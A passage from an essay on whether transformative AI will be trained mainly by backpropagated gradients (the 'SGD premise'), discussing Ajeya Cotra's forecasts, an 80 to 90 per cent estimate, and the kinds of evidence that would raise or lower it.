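Ajeya Cotra's forecasts do use the definition based on the industrial revolution. Shah and colleagues report that in 2020 her median date was 2052, and that in 2022 it was 2040, with a 15 per cent chance of arrival by 2030. She combined estimates of the computation needed, drawn partly from the human brain, with trends in cost, spending and algorithms. A forecast of this kind is based on the assumption that large-scale training will keep working, so an early date is not independent support for gradient training.

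The event also determines which system the SGD premise is about. If AI systems trained with SGD automate AI research, they may design successors that learn in another way. Evidence about SGD would then apply to the first systems but not necessarily to their successors, which might be the ones that transform the economy. Shah and colleagues hope that aligned systems will help to align the ones that follow. Under that plan, the first generation's training would matter even if later systems were trained differently.

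There seems to be about an 80 to 90 per cent chance that developers will use backpropagated gradients for most of a transformative system's weight training. The main reasons are that no other method comes close to matching them at large-scale pretraining, and that they have remained in use through several changes of architecture. This range is a judgement rather than a calculation, and someone who expects transformative AI only after 2050 should probably choose a lower one. SGD is less likely to directly shape most of what the system knows, since the system could learn a great deal after training.

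### Developments that should change the estimate

The most important evidence against the SGD premise would be a gradient-free method that matched Adam or Muon in pretraining with the same compute, and kept doing so as models grew. A single small-scale success would not be enough, because methods that work on small models often fall behind on larger ones. Another success in fine-tuning a pretrained model should change the estimate very little.

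A leading developer's adoption of an alternative to gradient training would be stronger evidence than a research paper, particularly if the company trained a whole model with it. Heavy spending on chips that can run neural networks but can't train them by backpropagation would also be stronger evidence, but only if the buyers planned to train models on the chips rather than just run existing ones.

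A new architecture alone should not lower the estimated probability that gradient training will last. If LeCun's world models overtook language models and still used gradients, confidence in the SGD premise should rise, because gradient training would have continued through the kind of change most likely to end it. A system that learned continually for years through ordinary gradient updates would also be good evidence that gradient training will last, because it would remove one of the main reasons to seek alternatives.

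AI systems' searches for better learning rules could raise or lower the estimated probability that gradient training will last. If the systems could choose any rule and kept choosing gradient-based ones at large scale, that would be stronger evidence for gradient training lasting than human researchers' habit of using it. If they found a rule that learned better without gradients, the estimate should fall quickly, because the companies running the search would have the computing power to use the new rule.
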